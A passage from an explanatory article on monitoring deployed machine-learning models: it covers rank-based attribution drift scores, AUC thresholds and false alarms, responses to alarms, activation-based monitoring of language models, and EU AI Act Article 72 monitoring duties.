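| Income, debt, age | 0.79 | 1.00 | No |
| Debt, income, age | 0.72 | 0.91 | No |
| Age, debt, income | 0.64 | 0.81 | Yes |

Debt can overtake income as the most important feature without setting off an alert. The score also depends only on the order of the live attributions, not their size. If income's importance rose to 0.9 and the other two features fell to almost zero, the score would still be 1. This helps explain why the order of feature importance did worst overall in Mougan Navarro's comparison, where its readings were unstable and sometimes stopped rising while the shift continued to grow. The score is quick to calculate and easy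 to explain, but operators shouldn't take a month without alerts as evidence that nothing has changed.

### Thresholds and false alarms

No single AUC makes a good threshold for explanation shift. If old and new cases are really alike, the detector's AUC still varies around 0.5 by chance. With n old and n new cases in the detector's test set, its standard deviation is about

1 / √(6n)

which gives these thresholds for a false alarm rate of 5%:

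| Test cases from each period | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.595 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.530 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.510 |

An AUC of 0.56 is unremarkable with 50 cases but strong evidence of a shift with 500. With very large samples, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to affect a decision. If an operator checks each model weekly, even a correct 5% threshold will produce two or three false alarms per model a year.

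The reading also depends on the model and the detector, so a company can't copy a threshold from one of its models to another. For the same change in the census data, in which half of the new cases came from a group absent from training, the thesis reports AUCs from 0.52 to 0.625 across pairs of models and detectors. Very simple decision trees barely reacted to the new group, probably because they used too few features for the change to matter.

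Measuring ordinary variation first is safer. Mougan Navarro drew 1,000 random samples from the original California data and compared their readings with those from other states to judge which features had changed. An operator can do the same with past periods, for example by comparing last January with the January before. Unlike random sampling from a single year, this keeps seasonal changes from raising an alarm every winter.

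The operator should also set thresholds by comparing the time it takes to check an alarm with the harm a missed fault could do. If a check takes an hour and a missed fault could harm patients, the operator should accept many false alarms. But people who receive too many alarms soon stop reading them, so it may be better to put weak alarms in a weekly list and send urgent messages only for large shifts in important features.

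### What to do after an alarm

Retraining can be the wrong fix, even though it is often the first idea. Decker and colleagues point out that it may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but is ineffective against a defective sensor. If the operator retrained on records with the anaesthetic field left blank, the model would learn to predict without information that the hospital could restore by repairing a link.

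When monitoring raises an alarm, the first step is to look at the raw values of the features behind it and ask the people who record them what has changed. Blank fields, swapped codes and new units are usually easy to recognise. If the data are in order, the next step is to obtain true outcomes for two samples of recent cases. A random sample estimates the overall error, and a sample of the cases that caused the alarm shows whether the errors are concentrated there.

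| What the operator finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Corrupted or missing data | Repair the source and correct the affected decisions |
| Inputs have changed, but error has not | Keep the model and update the comparison data |
| Error has risen for a new kind of case | Send those cases to people until there are enough examples to retrain |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Retrain on recent outcomes, or withdraw the model |

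Before replacing a model, the operator should check the new version for spurious features, because retraining can restore one that someone removed by hand.

### Language models

A language model's input has no fixed columns. The third word of one prompt is unrelated to the third word of the next, so an operator can't plot the error due to "word 3" over time. Mougan Navarro leaves open whether explanation shift is useful for text.

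One replacement is a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Decker and colleagues used them for recordings of spoken digits, which had over 50,000 values each. They paired old and new recordings by activations instead of raw sound, then calculated the damage for 32 frequency bands. The network had learned only from recordings of men. As the share of women in the new recordings rose, XPE assigned more of the damage to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices. For text, an operator could train a detector on embeddings of old and new prompts. The operator could tell from a high AUC that users are asking for different things, but not whether the answers are worse.

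Named directions inside the model are easier to interpret. *Persona Vectors* (2025) proposes using its directions for traits such as flattery to screen training data and to monitor a model in use. An operator could record the average activation along each direction every week and read the conversations behind any rise, somewhat like using the plots of individual features in the hospital. Internal features can be inconsistent, so the operator would need to investigate a change in the average before treating it as a finding.

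None of these measurements can replace checking the model's answers. Running the same test prompts after every update shows whether the model itself has changed. Having people grade a random sample of recent conversations shows whether it still works for what users now ask. An operator needs both, since a model can keep passing the old tests while its users move on to questions it answers badly. Another language model can grade the sample more cheaply, but that model can also change, so people should regularly regrade some of the conversations.

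### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Monitoring will also become a legal duty for some systems. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the AI system's technical documentation.

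The article does not prescribe any particular technique, such as Shapley values or AUC thresholds. A provider could probably comply without explaining any decisions, for example by regularly checking outcomes for a random sample. Attributions would be more useful for the analysis, when the provider has to find out why performance has changed.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
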